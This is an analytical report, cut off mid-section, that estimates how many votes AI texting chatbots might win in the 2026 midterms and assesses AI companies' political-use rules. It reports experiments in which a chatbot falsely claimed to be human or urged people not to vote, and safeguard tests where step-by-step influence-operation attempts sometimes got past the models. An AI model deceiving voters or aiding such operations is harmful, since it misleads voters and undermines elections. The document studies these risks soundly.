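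These numbers may be consistent. If Vector counts only exchanges of ten or more texts as conversations, a 5–10% response rate would mean conversations with 0.5–2% of the people texted, and 1% falls within that range. Sending several texts to each person would also make the rate per text lower than the rate per person. But a company selling AI texting benefits from reporting a high rate. Even by the campaigners' own count, the rate in Wisconsin was at most a fifth of the one NPR reports.

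The cost of each conversation depends heavily on the reply rate. Suppose Ortiz pays 3 cents per text. If 1% of people reply, each conversation costs her about $3, close to what Chen and colleagues paid through Meta. If 10% reply and stay to talk, it costs about 30 cents. This tenfold difference is much larger than the roughly twofold gap between the most and least persuasive of the leading AI models. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise point out that, for digital content in general, exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

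A low reply rate also reduces what AI adds, because volunteers in many campaigns already answer voters' texts. If Ortiz texts the 9,000 persuadable voters on her list and 1% reply, she has 90 conversations. At ten minutes each, they would take 15 hours, which two volunteers could cover in a weekend. AI would save those hours, and might win over a few more people if it argues better than her volunteers. At ten minutes each, the 10,000 replies in Wisconsin would take nearly 1,700 hours, so AI saves more labor in a statewide race. It would also help if many people replied at once just before an election.

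### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text. The AI takes over when someone replies. Convos advises campaigns to limit the first message to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, says the AI answers within 30 seconds and in any language. He told Deseret News (2026) that voters can also text questions to the same number at any time until the campaign ends.

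The campaign first gives the AI its candidate's biography, policies and events, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differs from ChatGPT because it relies only on the client's material. CBS News describes the AI agents used in the midterms as large language models loaded with campaign-approved material, so his product may differ from ChatGPT in the information it uses rather than in the kind of technology.

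Restricting a chatbot to approved material should reduce how many false claims it makes. It may also make the chatbot less persuasive than the ones in most experiments, which could use anything from their training. Chatbots that couldn't use facts were much less persuasive in Canada and Poland, and a candidate's website contains far fewer facts than a leading model can supply.

The chatbots also record what voters care about, and campaigns use those records to plan later messages. But if only 1% of the people on the list reply, the campaign still has to guess about the other 99%, and the few who reply may have different concerns from everyone else.

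It is hard to tell how many campaigns adopted AI texting. Carroll told NPR that Convos had worked with ten campaigns in 2025, wanted more than a hundred in 2026, and was about halfway to that goal by the summer. Many clients prefer to keep quiet about using AI texting. Santalucia says candidates want to protect their methods and aren't sure how the public will react.

Vendors and strategists say that Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats. Wilson suggests that Democrats are warier because of AI's effects on the environment and on workers. AAPC's *2026 Member Survey* (2026) of American political consultants found a modest difference, with about 60% of Republican consultants reporting at least one advanced use of AI, compared with 52% of Democratic ones. Most consultants still used AI for internal tasks, so these figures are weak evidence about who uses it to text voters.

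But the Wisconsin group favored a liberal, and Ace Parsi, the candidate CBS News profiled, is a Democrat. Parsi was running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. He said he was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers without local support. He said that using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but that they were another way to make voters feel heard. Candidates with little money and few volunteers have more reason than most to try a cheap substitute for volunteers.

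Some established texting companies refused to offer the service. Josh Justice, who runs Peerly, told NPR that he doesn't think it is ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters, although he accepts using AI to analyze data or guide volunteers. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressives, worries that a chatbot will give false information or that someone will provoke it into saying something horrific in the candidate's name. These companies have a commercial interest because they compete with the AI vendors, but Rifkin's worry is reasonable, since an embarrassing screenshot could reach many more voters than the chatbot does.

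Jessica Alter, whose non-profit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, says that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI shouldn't be used to "rescue channels that people already hate". One Ohio voter told NPR she sometimes gets five political texts a day. Apple now lets people filter such messages out of their main inbox. A better chatbot can't solve either problem, because voters who don't read the first text never talk to it.

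### Testing whether AI texting wins votes

No randomized test of AI texting's effect on votes or turnout appears to be public. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that two-way texting by volunteers measurably affects voters' behavior, but that evidence doesn't show what AI adds.

Texting a random half of a list and then checking who voted would reveal little about the effect of the conversations, even with the 1.1 million people in Wisconsin. If talking with the chatbot raised turnout by 5 pp and 0.9% of people replied, the average effect over everyone texted would be 0.045 pp, about half the standard error of such a test. Any effect found would probably come mostly from the first text, which needs no AI. Ordinary texts from an unfamiliar sender raised turnout by 0.22 pp in the experiments that Mann and Haenschen reviewed.

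A better design would randomize people after they reply. Half would talk with the persuasive chatbot and half with one that only tells them when and where to vote. Working America's canvassing experiments used a similar design. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error on turnout would be about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect a difference of about 3 points. To measure AI's uplift, the campaign could have volunteers answer the second group instead of a chatbot.

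A texting company could easily build this into its software and check turnout in the voter file. But companies whose clients want secrecy may be reluctant to publish the results, and a company that can already sell its product by quoting reply rates has a reason not to check, because it might learn that the conversations don't win votes.

### How voters judge AI outreach

People who don't reply to a campaign's text may still think worse of the campaign for sending it. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a campaign's plan to contact people about an issue that mattered to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it wanted to inform or persuade.

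In both countries, people judged chatbots more harshly than human campaigners. They found the contact less acceptable, saw it as more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and expected less good to come of it. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future and thought worse of the organization behind it. The sixth outcome was willingness to take part, and the researchers don't report that AI consistently lowered it. These results suggest that AI outreach may damage a campaign's reputation, but they give less reason to think that labeling a chatbot as AI will reduce the number of people who talk to it.

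Openly trying to persuade people did similar damage, worsening five of the six outcomes in the United States and all six in the United Kingdom. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think the two penalties have different causes: people resist pressure to change their minds, and they also feel that a machine shouldn't be doing this job. A campaign can partly avoid the resistance to pressure by offering information, as in the Wisconsin texts, which invited questions. It can avoid the objection to machines only by using people or by hiding the AI, and some states now prohibit hiding it.

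Participants in this study read about a campaign's plan but didn't receive any texts, so their answers may not match what they would do. Convos claims that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting an AI. Andrew Missey, its other founder, told Campaigns & Elections that they also have longer conversations, though he called this evidence anecdotal. In the 2025 immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI, so disclosure doesn't seem to hurt a campaign once people are talking with the chatbot.

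Even a slight backlash could matter because far more people receive the texts than reply to them. If 1% of voters reply and the chatbot persuades 2% of those, the campaign gains one vote for every 5,000 people it texts. Driving away one supporter for every 5,000 people texted would cancel that gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch didn't measure votes, so nobody knows whether AI texts drive supporters away. A proper test would need to compare them with ordinary campaign texts, which also annoy people.

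### Chatbots that voters open themselves

Many voters already use ChatGPT or a similar assistant without a campaign recruiting them. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users, or roughly one adult in five, search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew survey that McQue cites. If only a tenth of that group asks about politics, that is still 2% of adults, about twice the share of Wisconsin voters who replied to the AI texts.

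These users want a question answered, so they are likely to pay attention. They may also return to the assistant many times during a campaign, which matters because the effect of one conversation fades. The assistant's answers aren't always reliable. McQue reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong and sometimes recommended candidates.

A campaign has little control over any of this. The AI company trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides what it may say about candidates. The voter chooses the question and can ask about both sides. Ortiz pays Convos for a chatbot that argues for her, but she can't make someone else's assistant do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a contest have equally good AI, power could pass to the companies that supply it, since they decide which positions their models will argue for.

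Ortiz can still publish clear, detailed pages about her policies, which assistants might find when they search the web. This could help a little-known candidate, because an assistant with no information about her can't give voters much of an answer. But her opponent can do the same at little cost, and neither candidate can choose which voters see the answers.

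## How many votes could be at stake

A campaign that texts a million voters and has a chatbot answer the replies would gain roughly 270 votes from the conversations. AI deserves credit for only part of that, because volunteers could have answered some of the replies, or the campaign could have spent the money on ads. The estimate comes from multiplying five numbers:

extra votes = people contacted × share who engage × extra effect × share that persists × share not canceled

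Engaging means reading a text or, for a chatbot, having a conversation. The extra effect is what AI adds among the people who engage. The fourth number is the share of the effect that lasts until election day, and the last is how much remains after the other side uses the same tools. The result is the number of votes the candidate gains. If those votes come from the opponent, the margin changes by twice that number.

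The table shows three cases and where each number comes from.

| Factor | Tailored texts | Chatbot texts | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1 million (assumed) | 1 million (assumed) | 1 million (assumed) |
| Share who engage | 20% (assumed) | 2% (assumed, guided by measured reply rates) | 10% (reported by the industry) |
| Extra effect | 0.05–0.7 pp (assumed effect × gain in survey experiments) | 4 pp, less the effect of the alternative (survey experiments) | 8 pp (survey experiments) |
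| Share that persists | 1/3 (survey experiments) | 1/3 (survey experiments) | 1/3 (survey experiments) |
| Share not canceled | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) |
| Extra votes | 33–470 | up to 270 | 2,700 |

These totals are rough because only the reply rates come from real campaigns that used AI. The estimates of the effects come from studies of paid participants or from guesses.

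### Tailored texts

If 20% of a million people read a text and it raises the candidate's support among them by 1 percentage point, the campaign gains 2,000 votes, before accounting for any fading of the effect. That is an average of 0.2 points over the whole list, about the same as the 0.22 points by which texts from unfamiliar senders raised turnout in field experiments. Changing someone's choice of candidate is probably harder than getting them to vote, so this estimate may be too high.

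*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personal data made chatbots about 5% more persuasive. A gain of that size would add 100 votes to the 2,000, or between 50 and 150 using the ends of the study's confidence interval. MIT News reports a 70% gain from the most favorable test of tailored ads, which would add 1,400 votes. If a third of the effect lasts until election day, these gains shrink to 33 and 470 votes. Tailoring could also lose votes, since GPT-4's tailored messages did 22% worse than its generic ones in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. The campaign would then lose 440 votes before the effect fades, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

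Even the 1,400 votes wouldn't all be due to recent AI, because the model behind the 70% gain only matched existing ads to people, which a campaign could have done before LLMs existed.

Picking a better message for everyone would add many more votes than a 5% gain from tailoring. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed, the average 2020 ad for a candidate below the presidential level moved stated vote choice by 1.2 percentage points, and the ads' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An ad one standard deviation above average was therefore about 40% more persuasive. Improving the text by that much would add about 800 votes before any fading, eight times as many as the 5% gain from tailoring.

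Simchon and colleagues' figure of 2,490 people per 100,000 would mean about 5,000 of the 200,000 readers here, more than twice as many as the text itself persuades. But the figure measures changes in how people rated an ad, not in how they voted.

### Chatbot texts

In the second case, 2% of the million people have a conversation, which is about twice the share who replied to the AI texts in Wisconsin. The conversation moves them 4 pp, more than the chatbots in the American presidential experiment managed and less than those in the Canadian one. A third of the effect persists:

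1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.04 × 1/3 ≈ 270 votes

All of this would be uplift if the campaign would otherwise have sent the same texts and ignored the replies. Volunteers could answer them instead, but 20,000 conversations of ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and message length, ordinary people were about half as persuasive as the AI. Volunteers as persuasive as those people would win about 130 votes if they answered everyone, so AI would add about 140. If the campaign had enough volunteers for only a quarter of the conversations, AI would add about 235.

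The campaign could also spend its money on ads instead of texts. A million texts at 3 cents each cost $30,000. Television ads cost about $170 per vote, so that money would win around 180 votes, 90 fewer than with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimated that online ads cost $100 per vote, so the same money would win 300 votes, slightly more than with the chatbot.

The comparison with ads leaves out people who read the first text and never reply. Under the first case's assumptions, the text alone would win about 670 votes after allowing for fading, which would make texting a better buy than ads at either price. But a campaign doesn't need AI to send that text.

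A backlash against AI texts would cancel the 270 votes if it cost the campaign one supporter for every 3,700 texts.

### The high case

The high case comes to about 2,700 votes. It assumes that 10% of people have a conversation, the top of the range of response rates that NPR reports for the industry, and that AI moves them 8 percentage points further than the alternative would. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, leading models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did. In Chen and colleagues' 2026 immigration experiment, chatbots beat a video by 6.8 points.

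Several of these assumptions are too favorable to AI. The 8 pp is a change in opinions on policies, which people change more easily than their preferred candidate. If the effect were instead 2.1 pp, the larger of the two increases in stated support in the American presidential experiment, the campaign would gain 700 votes, even before subtracting those volunteers could have won. Texts also have to be short, and when the AI's messages were limited, it beat ordinary people by only 5 pp, which would give 1,700 votes.

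How much of AI's advantage lasts matters to a campaign that starts early, and it has been measured directly. After a median of ten months, people who had talked with an AI were still 1.5 percentage points further toward its position than people who had talked with a human. Over 100,000 conversations, that is 1,500 votes (interval 500 to 2,400).

The estimate may be too low in other ways. The median conversation in those experiments lasted 14 minutes, so 100,000 of them would take over 23,000 hours, and few campaigns could find enough volunteers for that. If nobody else would have talked to these people, the AI's full effect of 12.9 pp would count, and the gain would be 4,300 votes. Average movement on a scale may also understate how many people change sides. Among participants who initially opposed the position they were assigned to hear, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared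 with 24–34% after talking with a human. If all 100,000 people were opponents and changed their votes as readily, AI's advantage over humans would be about 5,500 votes.

### The factor that matters most

The next table starts from the 270 votes in the chatbot case and changes one factor at a time. The ranges come from the campaigns and experiments already described.

| Factor | Range | Resulting votes |
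|---|---|---|
| Share who have a conversation | 0.5–10% | 67–1,330 |
| Effect of the conversation | 1.4–7.2 pp | 93–480 |
| Share that persists | 14–57% | 110–460 |
| Share not canceled | 0–100% | 0–270 |

Engagement, meaning how many people talk to the chatbot, matters most because its highest plausible value is 20 times its lowest. The same ratio is about five for the effect of a conversation and four for persistence. Doubling the reply rate would add 270 votes, while making the chatbot 50% more persuasive would add about 130. If a campaign or regulator could learn only one of these numbers, engagement would be the most useful.

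*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content, where the most widely seen items often reach tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical ones. A texting campaign can't increase its exposure as easily as this suggests, because it can pay to send more texts but can't pay most recipients to reply.

The estimate ranges from about 10 votes, with the first three factors at their lowest values, to about 4,100, with all three at their highest. The higher total is especially unlikely because a campaign that raises its reply rate probably does so by drawing in less interested people, who may end the conversation sooner and forget it faster.

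Persistence could be above the range in the table if the campaign sends its texts in the last two days before the election. Nearly all of the effect might then remain, for a gain of up to 800 votes. But by then many people have already voted, and most of the others have made up their minds.

### Comparison with real margins

A million contacts is a lot for most races. The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* lists 326,179 votes in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District, so texting everyone who voted there once would make only about a third of a million contacts. A million is realistic for a statewide race or for a party working in several districts.

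The Minnesota race was also one of the closest of 2026. The Democrat, Jake Johnson, led by 324 votes when a recount began on November 30, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). The next table compares the Minnesota race with three races from The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, whose totals are unofficial. The third column shows the fewest voters who could have changed the winner by switching sides. The last two columns show how many votes a campaign would gain from AI if it contacted as many people as voted.

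| Race | Margin | Switches needed | Chatbot case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 1st District | 324 | 163 | 87 | 870 |
| Texas, 2nd District | 5,581 | 2,791 | 76 | 760 |
| Michigan, 4th District | 6,504 | 3,253 | 98 | 980 |
| Florida attorney general | 151,877 | 75,939 | 2,200 | 22,000 |

The chatbot case wouldn't change any of these results, even if every vote came from the opponent. Only Minnesota's result would change in the high case or in a version that counts the AI's full 12.9-percentage-point effect. The other three races had margins of about 2 points, which most people would call close.

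If every vote gained comes from the opponent, the margin moves by about 0.05 percentage points in the chatbot case and about 0.5 in the high case. AI's effect would therefore have to be at the high end of the evidence to matter in a race decided by half a point.

Some small races are much closer than that. Four members of New Hampshire's 400-seat House won by a single vote in 2026, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). If Ortiz texted her 9,000 persuadable voters, she would gain two or three votes in the chatbot case and 24 in the high case. Either gain could decide a race that close, but so could one volunteer who drove a few supporters to the polls.

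### Whether small effects decide close elections

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter because fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. They are right, but the same argument applies to almost everything a campaign does. Johnson's opponent, Brad Finstad, could have made up 324 votes by having canvassers talk to about 13,500 of his likely supporters. Hewitt and colleagues found in simulations that choosing an above-average ad instead of a below-average one could easily decide a close election.

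Many campaigns already choose their ads this way, so AI has to improve on that practice. The testing company that supplied the archive worked in support of Democrats in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups before the 2022 election, and in all the Senate toss-ups of 2020 and 2022.

It is also much harder to predict where a few votes will matter than to pick out a very close race afterwards. Suppose a race could end anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 10-point win, with every margin equally likely. An advantage that moves the margin by 0.05 pp would change the winner in about one in 375 such races, and one that moves it by 0.5 pp would change the winner in about one in 38.

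If one party had this advantage in 40 competitive House races and contacted every voter in them, it could expect to gain about a tenth of a seat in the chatbot case and one seat in the high case. The gain wouldn't have changed control of the House in 2026, when, according to Skinner, Democrats won at least 259 seats, 41 more than a majority requires. It could matter when a party's majority depends on one or two seats.

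AI needs much less labor than other campaign methods. A party can run the same chatbot in 40 districts at once, which it can't do with its best canvassers, and a campaign with no volunteers can use one too. AI's total effect across many races is therefore a better reason for concern than its effect in any one race, provided that one side uses it much more than the other.

### When both sides use AI

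If both candidates contact the same number of people with equally good chatbots, their gains cancel out. If one campaign contacts a million people and its rival contacts 600,000, the first keeps 40% of its gain, or about 110 of the 270 votes.

Republicans seem to be somewhat ahead of Democrats in adopting AI. In the 2026 survey, 60% of Republican consultants and 52% of Democratic ones reported an advanced use of AI. If the parties' chatbot contacts differed in the same proportion, Republicans would keep about 13% of the advantage they would have if only they used chatbots, or some 36 votes per million contacts. This is only an illustration, because the survey covered many uses besides texting. Even if the parties use AI equally nationwide, it can still be used by only one side in a single race.

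AI could reduce or increase the advantage of money in campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with richer rivals, but they also think the best systems may go to those who already have the most resources. If everyone has similar chatbots, richer campaigns will probably have the advantage, because they can pay for more texts and so get more conversations. A poorer candidate gains most by adopting the tool before a richer opponent does.

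Even if the votes each campaign gains cancel out, both have paid for the texts, and voters have received twice as many. The extra texts would probably lower reply rates for everyone, so each campaign would gain less than if it had texted alone.

### Primaries, ballot measures and local races

Voters are easier to persuade when they know less about their choices. The ads that Hewitt and colleagues analyzed shifted stated vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in races below the presidential level in 2018, compared with 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

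In the field experiments on ballot measures, ordinary campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 percentage points. If a generic text had the same effect on the people who read it, the 200,000 readers in the first case would yield 6,400 votes before the effect faded. Tailoring would add 320 votes if it made the text 5% more effective, and about 4,500 if it made it 70% more effective. The other side would also be less likely to offset these votes, because in a ballot measure or primary it often has little money and may not use AI at all.

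A small electorate doesn't by itself make AI more powerful. If a district has a tenth as many voters, the margin in votes and the list of people to contact are both likely to be about a tenth as large. Ortiz might gain a larger share of the vote from a chatbot than a presidential candidate would, but with a list of 9,000 people, her gain would still be in the single digits or dozens of votes.

### Covert foreign operations

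A foreign government that secretly tries to influence an election may have few people who can write convincingly in the voters' language. Without a chatbot, it might leave replies unanswered, in which case using one would gain it all 270 votes per million contacts. It can also ignore disclosure laws and make false claims without worrying about a candidate's reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations.

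Reaching people is harder for such an operation because platforms and phone networks check who is using them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these checks to tighten as AI improves. An operation that sends a million texts also risks discovery, and discovery could help the candidate it opposes.

An operation might instead try to keep one candidate's supporters at home. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that research on digital campaigns has mostly measured average effects, which can miss effects on the groups a campaign targets. Suppose an operation reached 100,000 voters who favored Johnson by 80 to 20. It would have to lower their turnout by about 0.54 percentage points to erase his lead of 324 votes. That is a small change, but when researchers told chatbots to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting in 2024, they detected no effect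 even on people's stated intentions.

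## Whether AI companies' refusals fit the evidence

OpenAI mostly restricts the scale and targeting of political messages, while Anthropic mostly restricts deception. For example, OpenAI lets a campaign use ChatGPT to draft a speech but not an email to voters. Anthropic allows both, provided the email is truthful and doesn't hide where it came from.

### What the companies allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities". Demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The policies also forbid profiling people by their personal traits or inferring sensitive facts about them.

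OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* limits the company's ban on campaigning to "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools to analyze data, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches or scripts that a person will deliver. They may not use them to produce campaign emails, texts or posts, decide which voter should get which message, or run chatbots that talk with the public. OpenAI also prohibits messages written for particular individuals or segments, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It says the limits are meant to give governments and the public more time to adapt to AI.

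OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says they must not write anything "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". Neither developers nor users can override this rule. Models may write a persuasive speech for a general audience. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to talk him out of voting for his candidate. The model should give him arguments for the other side without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be its target.

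Anthropic's rules on political use used to be stricter. In February 2024 it barred candidates from using Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and barred everyone from using it for targeted campaigns. Later that year, Anthropic (2024) summarized its rules as a ban on promoting any "specific candidate, party or issue". Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) dropped this blanket ban because users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The update kept the restriction on voter targeting.

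Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer specifically bans targeting voters with personal data. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The policy prohibits false or misleading information about candidates and voting procedures, bots that claim to be human, and automated mass messages to voters that "conceal their artificial origin". Anyone who runs a public chatbot on Claude must tell users that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface.

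Google and Meta have also concentrated on deception. Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes, and Meta's terms for its Llama 4 models prohibited passing their output off as human work. But people can run Llama on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they ask it to do.

### How OpenAI has treated persuasion as a risk

Until April 2025, OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness before releasing them. It rated its o1 model a "medium risk" for political persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticized that grade for relying on raters' impressions. Anthropic's test measured changes in opinion, but they had doubts about it too, because it compared AI and human arguments on different claims instead of the same one. The people who read human arguments were also much more likely to have taken part more than once.

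OpenAI then stopped testing for this risk before release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead restrict political use through its terms of service and watch for violations. There is a reasonable case for this, because how many people a campaign reaches matters more than how persuasive each message is. An account that produces thousands of political messages is therefore a better warning sign than a high rating from a panel.

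But monitoring can't show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. OpenAI might no longer notice a change like the routine update that made GPT-4o more persuasive. It could have replaced the flawed test with a randomized one that measured opinions and included a campaign ad for comparison. Academics ran a study of this kind with 12,988 people only four months after OpenAI's announcement.

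### What models do when asked

In that August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to persuade the participant in every conversation. In their November study, the models agreed in all but one conversation, in which Claude presented both sides instead. Refusals therefore rarely prevented one-sided political persuasion in these studies.

The models didn't necessarily break their companies' rules. The chatbots argued about college tuition and the minimum wage, not about a candidate or a measure on the ballot, and the researchers didn't give them personal data. Other experiments came closer to what the companies now prohibit. GPT-4 tailored messages to people's demographics, and Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued for real candidates and tried to talk the other side's supporters out of voting. In December 2024, Chen and colleagues had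 Claude 3.5 Sonnet tell some participants that it was human.

Models may respond differently to a campaign's requests than to a researcher's. A campaign would normally name its candidate in the chatbot's instructions, which might make a model more likely to refuse, although a campaign that expected a refusal could leave the name out. OpenAI's main rule also depends on how many people will receive a message, but a request for one email usually doesn't show whether the email will go to one person or 9,000.

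*SpecEval* (2025) measured refusals more directly, auditing 16 models from six companies. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on following OpenAI's guidelines but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that its released models don't yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports much better results from the company's own test, which used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These scores are compatible with Claude's near-total compliance in the persuasion experiments because Anthropic counts honest campaign content as legitimate, so a model that refused to argue for higher wages would score lower.

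The models did less well in longer simulated conversations, in which someone tried to run an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time. If 6% of attempts succeed and each is independent, someone who tries 12 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic adds further monitoring after it releases a model, and repeated attempts are the kind of activity that monitoring should catch.

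Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human help. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

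A refusal can prevent harm, but it also turns away people with good reasons for asking. Whether it is justified depends on five things:

1. How severe the harm is, including harms such as deceiving someone that may not change any votes.
2. How much the model adds to what the user could already do.
3. Whether refusing prevents the harm or just sends the user to another model. Training can make even a small open model highly persuasive.
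4. What the refusal costs legitimate users, such as a challenger who can't afford a writer.
5. Whether the model can recognize the harmful request among similar innocent ones.

A simple inequality shows how these fit together. Let *h* be the share of requests of a certain kind that are harmful, *B* the harm the model would add in each of those cases, *d* the share of harmful users who couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and *C* the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Refusing does more good than harm if:

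*h* × *B* × *d* > (1 − *h*) × *C*

Suppose one request in ten is harmful, and half the people making those requests would simply use another model if refused. Refusing is then worthwhile only if fulfilling a harmful request does more than 18 times as much harm as turning away a legitimate user. If nine requests in ten are harmful, it needs to do only about a fifth as much. Nobody has measured these quantities for political requests, but in some cases one side outweighs the other by enough that rough guesses can settle whether to refuse.

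The table shows how the two companies' rules apply to five requests.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for rural voters | Allowed if a person delivers it, but a model might treat it as targeted | Allowed |
| Thousands of messages from a voter file | Banned | Allowed if truthful and open about using AI |
| Arguments aimed at inferred psychological weaknesses | Banned | Banned if manipulation impairs people's decisions |
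| A chatbot that hides that it is one | Banned, along with all public campaign chatbots | Banned |
| False polling information | Banned | Banned |

### A speech for rural voters

Suppose Ortiz asks for a speech for a meeting of farmers. Politicians have always talked about different things to different audiences, and reporters and opponents can hear what she says. Her opponent may well have staff who write speeches, so a refusal would hurt her more than him.

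One reason to refuse to write a speech for rural voters is that the user could turn it into a mass mailing without the model being able to detect it. A user might also say "rural voters" as a euphemism when asking for an appeal to racial or religious resentment. But a model can decline to write a bigoted speech and still write for farmers. Refusing would also prevent very little extra persuasion, because GPT-4's tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

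The looser rule is better here. OpenAI's help page allows the speech, but the *Model Spec* commits the company to restricting "messaging targeted at specific audiences", and its examples of banned requests include several that just name a demographic group. A model trained on those examples could easily refuse Ortiz something the company permits. OpenAI could fix this by adding an example of an acceptable speech for a particular audience.

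### Thousands of messages from a voter file

Ortiz now uploads the 9,000 names on her list and asks for a different message for each person. This request is much easier to recognize than one for a targeted speech, because the file contains names, party scores and predicted turnout.

The best argument for a ban is that microtargeted messages can be secret. Carrella and colleagues point out that when only the sender and recipient see a promise, opponents can't challenge it, and a party can make contradictory promises to different people. An LLM makes it practical to write thousands of such promises, and a party could do this in 40 districts at once. Voters might also object to a company feeding their data into an AI model without asking.

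The argument for allowing it is that tailoring adds little. Tailored texts would win Ortiz less than one extra vote at the 5% gain measured for chatbots, and only about four based on the most favorable experiment. She could get much of the same result with old-fashioned mail-merge software, which can insert a paragraph about schools into the letters to parents.

Because the gain from tailoring is small, she would lose little if OpenAI banned only tailoring. But its ban also covers a single email sent to everyone on her list, and a challenger with no professional writer needs help with that email more than she needs help with tailoring. The experiments on tailoring don't support that part of the ban. A better general message could win a campaign many more votes than tailoring, but campaigns are supposed to look for better arguments, and voters can judge a message that everyone receives.

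On balance, the evidence favors allowing truthful mass messages. A company worried about contradictory promises could require campaigns to publish every version they send. Anthropic's rule fits the evidence more closely, but it doesn't make clear whether Ortiz would be concealing an email's "artificial origin" if Claude drafted it and she sent it under her own name. A campaign needs to know whether this is allowed before it sends 9,000 such emails.

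### Arguments aimed at inferred psychological weaknesses

A consultant might give a model people's social media posts and ask it to work out who is lonely or anxious, then write messages that exploit this. OpenAI tells its models to refuse a similar request, for a letter that "plays on my neighbor John's insecurities", and to offer a letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

Someone who wanted looser rules could say that matching messages to personality has mostly changed how people rate ads, and that nobody has shown that it changes many votes. Manipulation is also hard to distinguish from legitimate persuasion. A leaflet about keeping local hospitals open appeals to people's fear of getting sick, and most of us would call that ordinary politics. Researchers who study how to protect people from manipulation may also need examples of it.

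The case for refusing is stronger for psychological targeting than for demographic tailoring. Using someone's loneliness against them wrongs that person even if their vote doesn't change. Few honest campaigns need a list of anxious voters, so refusing would hinder few of them. The evidence that the effect is small is also weaker, because nobody seems to have tested a leading model with detailed psychological data in politics.

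A refusal would stop careless consultants with almost no effect on anyone else, though a determined one could get around it by inferring the traits with one tool and then asking another for "a reassuring message about crime". Models should refuse to look for or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but should still help with messages about things voters have good reason to fear.

### A chatbot that hides that it is one

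Voters who think they are texting a volunteer don't get to decide whether to talk to a machine. That is a good reason to prohibit chatbots from posing as human even if, as Chen and colleagues found, claiming to be human doesn't make a chatbot more persuasive.

This finding can support either side. If lying gains a campaign nothing, the harm measured in votes is close to zero, but campaigns also lose nothing by telling the truth. The experiment didn't test whether disclosure makes people less likely to reply. If it does, a campaign might be tempted to lie, since few voters reply anyway.

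A model can often recognize a request to pose as a human, because the campaign has to write something like "you are Maria, a volunteer" in the chatbot's instructions. It can also refuse to deny being an AI when a voter sincerely asks, but it can't prevent a staff member from copying its replies into texts sent under her own name.

OpenAI's ban on every public campaign chatbot is harder to defend. A labeled chatbot could answer a voter's question about Ortiz's tax plan when none of her volunteers are available. The argument for the wider ban is that chatbots persuade better than leaflets and can make false claims that nobody at the campaign has checked. A company could reduce the risk of false claims by limiting the chatbot to approved material, as the texting vendors say they do. Requiring disclosure addresses the deception and still lets small campaigns use the technology.

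### False polling information

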